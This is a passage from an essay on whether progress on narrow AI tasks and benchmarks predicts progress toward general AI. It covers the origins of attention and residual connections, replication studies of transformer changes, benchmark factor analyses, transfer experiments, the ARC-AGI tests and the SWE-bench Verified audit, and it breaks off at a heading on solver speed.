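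The record since 2019 mostly fits Sutton's lesson. Language models have overtaken many programs that researchers designed for summarising, translating or answering questions. But the lesson also implies that much of the work that raised benchmark scores in any given year would prove useless, because it built knowledge into programs that learning methods later outperformed. The lesson also doesn't identify which learning method leads to AGI. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models do, because they learn by imitating what people write rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

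### What translation and image recognition supplied

Today's models contain at least two components that began as solutions to narrow problems. One of them, attention, was a repair to machine translation. In 2014 a neural translation program read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a single list of numbers of fixed length, from which a second network wrote the translation. Long sentences lost detail on the way. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network look back at the original. Before it writes each word, it gives every word in the source sentence a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent the source words. If the scores are e₁, …, eₙ, the weight on word j is

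exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns to score from example translations, so nobody has to label which French word goes with which English one.

That formula isn't specific to French or English. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped the word-by-word reading and built a network, the transformer, largely out of attention. In a transformer, each word in a passage attends to other words in the same passage. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of words by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, turns the scores into weights as before, and uses the weights to mix the values. It can do this for all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors and made training much more efficient.

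Vaswani's team also worked mainly on translation. OpenAI then took the half of the transformer that generates text and pretrained it on ordinary prose to make its first GPT model, and the later general-purpose models were developed from that model. This would have been hard to predict from translation scores, since the 2014 program by Bahdanau and his colleagues only roughly matched the best system of the older type on English-to-French.

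Residual connections came from image recognition. A deep network passes its input through many layers in turn, and by 2015 researchers had found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse, even on the training images. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft had each layer add its input x to its usual output F(x), so that the layer needs to learn only a correction to x. When no correction would help, the layer can learn to add zero and do no harm. The addition also gives the training signal a direct path back to the early layers. If each of 100 ordinary layers multiplied that signal by 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent of it would reach the first layer.

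A transformer puts a residual connection around each attention step and around the small network that processes each word between those steps. Residual connections and attention have both proved hard to improve on. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. None of their four alterations to the residual connections helped, and three clearly harmed performance. Replacing the attention weights with weights that need not add up to one cut average accuracy on 12 tests from 48 to 32 per cent.

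Other celebrated work on narrow tasks contributed much less to later research. Deep Blue searched through possible chess moves very quickly and judged the resulting positions with knowledge its engineers had entered by hand, much of it in special-purpose chips. That knowledge was useless for anything but chess. The search is harder to classify, because Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for general methods and AlphaGo relied on search too. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by using many separate techniques to analyse clues and rank possible answers. IBM tried to turn it into an adviser for doctors, had little success, and sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. The language models that can now answer quiz questions do not descend from Watson.

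Hand-designed image features are a more worrying example, because a whole field worked on them for years. Before 2012, the usual image-recognition program measured quantities chosen by researchers, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of a picture, and only its final stage learned from data. Better features brought better benchmark scores. Then a neural network that learned its own features won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and most of the earlier methods soon fell out of use. The field's lasting contribution was its large collections of labelled photographs, which made the 2012 result possible and which He and his colleagues later used for training. A forecaster who took the scores of 2010 as a sign that better methods were accumulating would have been wrong.

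A method that contains no knowledge of its subject and learns what it needs from data will not necessarily last. That test correctly separates attention and residual connections, which have lasted, from hand-designed features, which have not. But the long short-term memory network, an earlier design for handling sequences, also contained no subject knowledge, and the transformer displaced it in language modelling. Anyone who applied the test in 2014 would have wrongly expected long short-term memory networks to last.

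### How many published improvements work elsewhere

Attention and residual connections make narrow research look more fruitful than it was, because their histories are told only because they succeeded. A fairer test would consider all the proposed ideas, including those that failed. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) came close to this for the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Researchers had published many changes to the transformer's design in the three years after 2017, usually with experiments that showed an improvement. The team rebuilt a wide selection of 51 variants in one codebase and gave them all the same training settings. They pretrained each variant on web text, then trained it further to answer questions, summarise news stories and solve language-understanding problems. They also trained each one from scratch to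 translate English into German.

Most of the variants did not meaningfully beat the original transformer. Those that did were mostly small adjustments, or they made the model larger or slower, or their inventors had developed them in the same code the team used for the test. That last group suggests that some published gains depend on software details unrelated to the idea.

The team checked whether implementation errors or poor tuning could explain the other methods' weak results. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct. They also tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still fell short of the original transformer. More patient tuning might still have made a few of the other methods work, but a method that works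 only after patient tuning for each new use is not very general.

Transparent attention, one of the failures, gives later parts of a network direct access to earlier layers. Like attention, it came from research on machine translation. In the test it did slightly better than the original transformer at translation, scoring 26.80 against 26.62 on the usual scale. After pretraining, however, it scored 54 on the language-understanding problems, against 72 for the original. Translation scores alone would not have shown that attention would help on other tasks and transparent attention would not.

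Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the exercise with 19 changes, nearly all of them newer. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its results varied by chance. Seven changes had no effect distinguishable from this variation, six seemed to hurt and six seemed to help. With 19 comparisons, a few apparent improvements will be flukes, and only two remained after the team corrected for this. With one of the two, training broke down from all three starting points when the team used a model with 3 billion parameters. The other, which sets small attention weights to zero, raised average accuracy by about one percentage point.

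These rates are low, given that nearly all the inventors had reported gains. But neither study measures how often narrow research produces something that a general system needs. Both tested changes to a design that already worked very well. Large improvements to such a design may be rare, and neither study would have included an idea as different from its predecessors as attention was in 2014. Neither team chose its candidates at random, and Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each one.

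Most of the changes that did help in the test by Narang and colleagues helped on several tasks at once, and some have since become standard. One was SwiGLU, a different formula for the small network between attention steps, which Zhao and colleagues were using in their unmodified model by 2026. Another was the mixture of experts, in which only part of a very large network is active for each word. Many of the largest models now use it. The premise that most methods carry over still looks false, at least for published improvements to transformers. A weaker version, that a minority carry over and spread widely, fits the evidence much better.

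### Whether one Atari result counts

The weaker version may be enough to support the claim that more narrow research brings AGI nearer on average, because researchers can keep what works and ignore the rest. If one new method in ten cuts the cost of training by 5 per cent and developers discard the other nine, the average saving is still 0.5 per cent per method, before counting the cost of the research.

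That cost can be large, however, and can go beyond salaries. Mitchell describes repeated cycles in which impressive results on narrow tasks led to big promises, the promises failed, and the funding disappeared. After the collapse of the late 1980s, the field's reputation was so poor that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. A wave of narrow success could thus set back the whole field, including the researchers with better ideas. In the longer run the effect seems to have been positive, since neural-network research survived and the commercial successes of the 2010s helped to attract the investment that later paid for large models. But an average over forty years does little to help a forecaster interpret a single new result.

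In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience in each. On a standard set of games, its typical score relative to a human player's was about 2.8 times the previous best. Both men took it for granted that machine learning was relevant to AGI. Christiano expected fairly steady progress in any area with many competent people and a lot of money, and he expected AGI to come from such an area. Yudkowsky thought AGI could come from a sudden advance in a neglected area.

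EfficientZero built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero trained that model only on rewards, estimates of how well the game was going, and move choices, which give very little information at each step. EfficientZero also compared the model's prediction of the next situation with its representation of what appeared on the screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, found the idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

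Yudkowsky first read the result as refuting Christiano's view, because he thought it came from the most AGI-like part of current research. But he distrusted the figure of 2.8. He wanted to know how much more experience the previous best program would have needed to reach the same level, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that a version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but he estimated that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, which made another fourfold improvement unremarkable.

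He also thought few people had been trying. The previous best program on this benchmark came from a small academic group and already had the better kind of prediction, but it lacked MuZero's search. A team willing to do the engineering could therefore expect a large gain from combining the two. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project of that size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a big advance, and its success would have counted somewhat against his view. As with AlphaGo's rating, how strong the score was as evidence depended on how hard others had already tried, which benchmark tables don't record.

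Yudkowsky answered that the neglect of Atari proved his point. If DeepMind could neglect such a large improvement for two years, people could also neglect the line of work that led to AGI. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transforming the economy to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and he estimated that sample-efficient Atari received at least a thousand times less effort than that. He said he would be really surprised, and would change his mind, if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots, because much larger and better-funded teams were already working on that problem.

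Later events support Christiano's view of where to look for progress. The general-purpose models came out of language modelling, which was already a much busier field than Atari, and investment in it rose steeply as the stakes became clear. When developers later added reinforcement learning to those models, they mostly did not use EfficientZero's kind of search or its learned model of the game. A forecaster who treated the Atari result as a major step toward AGI would probably have been misled.

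Yudkowsky made another complaint, which holds whoever was right about Atari. He had earlier posted a graph of results that people might take as support for Christiano's steadier picture. He said that if a fourfold jump on an obscure benchmark should hardly change anyone's mind, then neither should most of the points on that graph.

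## Whether gains on one task predict gains on others

Yudkowsky's complaint would matter less if scores on different tasks rose together, because even an obscure benchmark would then measure more than performance on its own task. How much we can infer from a single score depends partly on how the system achieved it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

AI researchers usually compare systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that they should instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defined intelligence. Estimating that efficiency requires knowing what a system started with and how much practice it has had. Suppose two programs each win 90 per cent of their games against the same opponent, one after a hundred games of practice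 and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but unless its programmer built in a lot of knowledge about the game, the program with less practice is much better at learning and will probably pick up the next game faster too.

Developers can therefore raise a program's score on one task without making it better at learning others. With enough training examples, the program may only need to find a stored case that resembles the new one. With more computing power, it can search through more possibilities or generate its own practice examples. Developers can also build in knowledge of the task themselves, as Deep Blue's engineers did.

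Chess programs misled people for this reason, and Chollet concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is to learn many new skills. He thought that people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds were crediting the program with the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

Skill at individual tasks is still relevant to AGI. A company that trained a system on enough tasks, one at a time, might get it to match people on most of them. But the system would fail at tasks nobody had prepared it for, and the definition of AGI includes those. How far this strategy can go depends on whether training one skill makes the next one easier to train.

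### Photographs from the web and from the field

The first large body of evidence came from image recognition. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the 2012 competition, was the field's main benchmark for a decade, and most researchers assumed that a network that did better on it would also do better on other pictures. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this with 16 networks that correctly classified between 71.6 and 80.8 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures. They tried each on 12 other collections, including pictures of food, cars, pets and flowers.

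They used each network in three ways: they froze it and trained only a simple classifier on its final internal measurements, continued training the whole network on the new pictures (fine-tuning), and trained the same design from scratch. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other collections was 0.99 for frozen networks, 0.96 for fine-tuned ones and 0.55 for those trained from scratch. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.) The last figure was low largely because of the small collections, and it rose to 0.86 on collections with at least 10,000 training pictures.

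The frozen networks reached a correlation of 0.99 only because the team had retrained all 16 with the same settings. With the publicly released versions, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four common training settings. Together these changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed accuracy on other tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. A developer could gain a fraction of a point on ImageNet and lose far more on other tasks without the loss appearing on the leaderboard.

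Kornblith later co-wrote a study with a much less encouraging result. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six image collections that specialists had assembled for practical purposes: wild animals caught by automatic cameras, the retinas of diabetic patients, proteins in human cells, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and land seen from satellites. Among networks that scored above 70 per cent on ImageNet, an increase of ten points there was associated with an increase of 2.9 points on the proteins, 1.1 on the animals, and half a point or less on each of the other four collections.

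On the retina pictures, at least, the networks still had room to improve, so the flat line does not just mean that they had reached the limit of what the pictures allow. The winner of an open competition had scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues improved their own results by using larger images, more training data and more varied distortions of the training pictures. With these changes, an old network called ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

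The two studies looked at networks of similar quality, so network quality does not explain why they disagree. Averaging explains some of the disagreement, because Kornblith and colleagues combined 12 collections, which smoothed out the irregularities of each. The source of the pictures probably matters more. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 of the earlier collections, like ImageNet, had come from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Recognising car models and recognising dog breeds are different tasks, but the photographs people post of cars and dogs have a lot in common. Twelve tests that share an origin therefore provide much less evidence of broad transfer than 12 unrelated ones.

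### One factor behind many scores

Language models let researchers compare far more varied tasks, since the same model can answer questions about law, solve equations and write programs. Researchers can tabulate each model's score on each test and look for patterns. Psychologists have done the same with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others.

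Factor analysis estimates how much of such a table a few hidden quantities could account for. With a single hidden quantity g, it assumes that

score of model i on test j ≈ wⱼ × gᵢ + a remainder peculiar to that test,

where the weight wⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on g. If all the scores are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their weights. Tests with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should have a correlation of 0.72. If one set of weights reproduces nearly all the correlations, one factor is enough. If not, the analyst adds another. Principal component analysis is a closely related method, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Both methods give results as a share of the variance, meaning the variation among the models' scores.

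In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. Together the factors explained 82 per cent of the variance, and none explained more than 33 per cent. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so progress on one could come with a loss on the other. The three factors did not fit the data very well, which is common in such a small sample, but a second method better suited to small samples gave nearly the same factors.

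Later studies come closer to a single factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance in 77 models' scores on eight benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which draws on a wider range of tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the first component captures about half of the variance.

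Whether two benchmarks test the same subject seems to make surprisingly little difference to how similarly they rank models. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These regularities can support predictions. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks that take many steps.

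### What the common factor might be

The common factor in language models' benchmark scores may reflect the models' size rather than a general ability that any good benchmark would measure. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component of the scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Larger models do better at almost everything, so size may be a common cause of all their scores, as cheaper computing was of progress in both chess and weather forecasting. If size has a correlation of 0.8 with scores in law and 0.8 with scores in arithmetic, and nothing else connects the two subjects, their scores will still have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of the same size, however, a high score in law would be no reason to expect a high score in arithmetic.

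Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning exercises. The average correlation between two exercises was also 0.64 here. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. If size had been the only connection, it would have fallen to almost zero. The remaining correlation could reflect a shared ability, or the amount and quality of training data, which a parameter count leaves out.

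Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusion caused by size. In the standard analysis, one factor took 72 per cent of the variance that the exercises shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the three largest factors took 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But that analysis also lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, so that they change slowly near the bottom and top of the scale. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, with size contributing little. Whether scores appear to contain one general factor depends partly on how the analyst assumes that ability translates into scores.

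How closely benchmarks agree depends partly on which models are compared. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will tend to agree when their results cover many years of models. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would come near the bottom of almost any ranking, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, near the top. Nearly all the models in these studies are also transformers that were trained on much the same web text.

The correlations would be quite different if the table included other kinds of machine. If five language models scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 at chess and exactly the same at mathematics, the correlation between the two would be perfect. Adding two chess engines that scored 100 at chess and 0 at mathematics would lower it to −0.47. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low rating on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. A study of language models can reasonably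 leave out chess engines, but a factor found without them cannot show that progress in narrow systems predicts broader progress.

Even among language models, two different explanations would produce the same correlations between tasks. Epoch AI calls them the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who raises it improves all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. A gain in programming would predict a gain in mathematics in either world, but in the contingent world it would do so only while companies kept paying for work on both.

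Epoch AI found a slight sign that gains across tasks depend on what each developer chooses to work on. The sign appears in the second component of its analysis, which is barely distinguishable from noise. This component separates Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 from OpenAI's models of that period. The Claude models were relatively good at practical work on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the benefits had apparently not spread to everything else.

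### Training on one subject and testing on others

Experiments can separate the two explanations better than tables of scores can, because researchers can train a model on a single subject and see what else changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, and trained them on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are some of their results, in per cent.

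| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

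The copies ended up with similar mathematics scores, but imitation made the model worse at four of the other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved all of them. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 models released by other teams. They also found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's internal representations and word choice much less than imitation had, which may be why it did less damage. A forecaster who saw only the mathematics scores could not have told which copy had improved more broadly.

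The transfer is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from one test. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average proportional gain on other tasks by the average proportional gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they report about 80 per cent across the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine). Without the planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7, the figure falls to about 15 per cent. Imitation raised the planning score even more, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to present an answer in the required form.

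*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims and was then evaluated on a standard test of 500 other problems. The original model had scored 13 per cent, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Imitation taught it the template and raised the score to 55 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.

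Gains across tasks may not depend on training on mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scored the answers. Training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. This suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining. The models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and answered without extended reasoning, so larger ones might behave differently.

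*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. Some of these benchmarks used unfamiliar software, and one consisted of tasks that take hours. The researchers think the model learned to see work through to the end and gained little new subject knowledge. However, they studied a single training run, and the 20-point gain on the longest tasks amounts to four extra tasks out of 20.

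Other experiments found that narrow training harmed performance on other tasks. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes work in which training on code alone lowered mathematics scores by about 3 per cent, and training on mathematics and logic puzzles lowered programming scores by about 23 per cent. Training on all three gave the best overall result. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual puzzles and games, and found that broad training helped with unfamiliar categories of puzzle, but narrow training could teach a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated minimum accuracies, rather than measuring actual ones, for models trained in one of four fields and tested in another. Nine of the 12 pairings improved on the original model, and mathematics was the most useful field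 to train on.

Training on one subject can improve performance in another, so gains in different subjects are not entirely independent. But forecasters can't use a fixed ratio to predict gains in one subject from gains in another, because even the direction of the effect depends on the subject and the training method. All these experiments also began with a model that was already broad, so they show what narrow training does to such a model but provide little evidence that narrow training could produce one.

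### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper included a benchmark meant to measure the learning of new skills. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from task to task and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so extensive knowledge should help little.

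Scores stayed low for years and then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, had verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of 52 cents a task. By then the foundation had introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has harder grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best result in the foundation's 2025 competition, where entrants had limited hardware, was 24 per cent. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a costlier system, which collects many candidate answers from leading models and uses a model to judge the reasoning behind them. It scored 72.9 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It also scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks had played no part in its design, so its abilities did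 transfer, though between two very similar sets of puzzles.

Even on these tests, engineers can raise a score without making a model better at learning. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes an attempt at ARC-AGI-2 within 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. One model's score rose from 25.00 to 56.67, largely because the team removed parts of the network to free memory for longer reasoning. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than 1,000-fold in efficiency. A ranking by accuracy alone would place such systems close together, even though they are far from equal by Chollet's definition.

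A correct grid may also reflect only a partial grasp of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) had models do five more exercises with each rule, including defining it, generating new examples and inverting it. Three leading models produced 84 to 89 per cent of the grids correctly, but passed all five exercises on only 38 to 58 per cent of the tasks. Most of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five, since someone who passes each of five unrelated exercises 80 per cent of the time will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time. The results for single exercises are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 88 per cent of the grids correctly but could define the rule in only 67 per cent of the tasks.

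The third version of the test, from March 2026, puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so it has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores the system on how few actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. People can solve all the games. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that had scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37 per cent. The two figures are not on the same scale because the newer test's scoring is stricter, but near-perfect performance on the original puzzles did not predict success on these games.

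Scores have risen very fast since March, when the best was 0.50 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it gave Astra 62.7 per cent with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it also gave Astra 99.9 per cent with a harness that has OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use.

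*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports an even wider gap. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1 per cent in NVIDIA's harness. The harness let the model write programs to simulate the game and keep notes on what it had learned, and required it to make a prediction before each batch of actions. Developers can study the public games in advance, so the 85.1 per cent is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games would be.

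OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Part of the dispute is whether a harness counts as part of the system being tested. On Chollet's account, building human knowledge into a harness is one way to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. If a harness contains advice that is useful only in these games, part of the score comes from its designers. But a better memory and a routine for checking predictions would help in many unfamiliar situations, so it seems fair to count them as part of the system. NVIDIA's harness relies mostly on general features like these, but it also includes 50 lines of instructions for the games.

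*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that, even without a harness, the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Goodhart's law makes this more worrying, because companies now compete on ARC-AGI-3 and can train models on similar games. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the exact problems, but they don't reveal how much it has trained on similar ones. A rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is still stronger evidence of better learning than the same rise on a benchmark with published problems.

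### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified illustrates the risk of making benchmark problems public. It has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Companies widely quoted their scores as a measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for that purpose, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

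The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 per cent of the benchmark, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests favour models that have seen the original solution, because they can reproduce details that the tests require but other correct solutions may lack. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

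Comparisons with other benchmarks would not have revealed the fault. In Epoch AI's analysis, SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23 on the general component, within the range of 0.19 to 0.30 for the other major tests. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have usually been trained on more recent web text, including solutions to published problems. A score that partly reflects memorized solutions can therefore rise along with scores that reflect ability.

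Scores near the top of the scale were probably the least reliable. If the grading rejects correct solutions to 16 per cent of the problems, a capable model that had never seen them would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. An improvement from 85 to 90 per cent might then come mainly from memorising more of the answers.

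## What optimisation research has contributed

If the parity claim is right, a forecaster who follows only machine learning may be following too few fields. The complexity theorist listed optimisation first among the fields that might matter about as much as machine learning. Optimisation includes two kinds of research, which have had very different connections with today's models.

Researchers of the first kind build solvers for problems like this one. Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of timber. A cabinet takes 6 hours and 1 sheet and earns 5, and a bench takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns 4. The problem is to choose the number of cabinets, x, and benches, y, that maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6. This is a linear program because earnings, labour and timber all grow in proportion to x and y. The solution is 3 cabinets and 1.5 benches, which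 earn 21.

Benches can only be sold whole. A problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program, and it is much harder to solve than one that allows fractions. Rounding down to 3 cabinets and 1 bench earns 19, but 4 cabinets and no benches earn 20. To find that answer, a solver splits the problem into cases, such as "at most one bench" and "at least two". Even with fractions allowed, no plan in the second case can earn more than 18, so a solver that already has a plan worth 20 can discard that case without searching it. Real problems have thousands of variables and far too many cases to check. Much of the progress in solvers has therefore come from discarding cases sooner.

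Researchers of the second kind design training optimisers, the rules that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. These also search for a low value of a function, but the function may have billions of variables, and nobody expects a proof that the result is the best possible. Developers want a network that does well on data it has not seen, so they don't even want the exact minimum on the training data.

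### Grace's six domains

MIRI published *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) in the year of the thread. It compares data on SAT solvers (which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. Grace wanted to know how fast a self-improving AI might progress, but the data are also evidence about which fields were advancing.

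The main difficulty was separating the effect of better algorithms from that of faster computers. Grace used tests that ran old and new programs on the same hardware where she could. Elsewhere she estimated the contribution of hardware and subtracted it. For SAT she compared the best times in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests. On average a problem took 35 per cent less time after two years, or about 19 per cent less per year. (Her summary gives 5 to 15 per cent a year for SAT, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) Times improved by 24 per cent a year on problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9 per cent a year on those that had taken less than one second.

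Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Go programs had gained about one stone a year. Hardware accounted for about half of the improvement in each game. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. The natural reading is that if faster chips doubled performance ten times over some period, better algorithms doubled it another five to ten times. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the estimate, but "with low confidence".

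The caution is reasonable. Grace pointed out that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and that her physics examples came from a report arguing for more funding. People also singled out mixed-integer programming after seeing its solvers roughly double in speed every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the chief executive of a solver company designed the best-known benchmark of this kind and analysed the results himself.

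Progress in machine learning looked much worse. Grace found "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. She quoted a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought the best software for language and vision tended to plateau well below human ability, after which improvement was very slow and difficult. In a separate email, Davis recalled a translation researcher whose system had scored 0.37 on the usual scale, compared with 0.35 for the competition. An expert in his department had assured him that two points were a real achievement.

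A forecaster who ranked the six domains by speed of progress in 2013 would therefore have put solvers near the top and machine learning near the bottom. This ranking would have depended partly on the choice of measure. As Grace noted, an extra percentage point of accuracy may add more to a translation program's usefulness at 90 per cent accuracy than at 30 per cent, so usefulness may rise steadily even as gains in accuracy slow. But even with a better measure, the ranking would have been a poor guide to the next decade, because attention and pretraining on web text were not yet part of the field she was measuring.

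### How much faster solvers became

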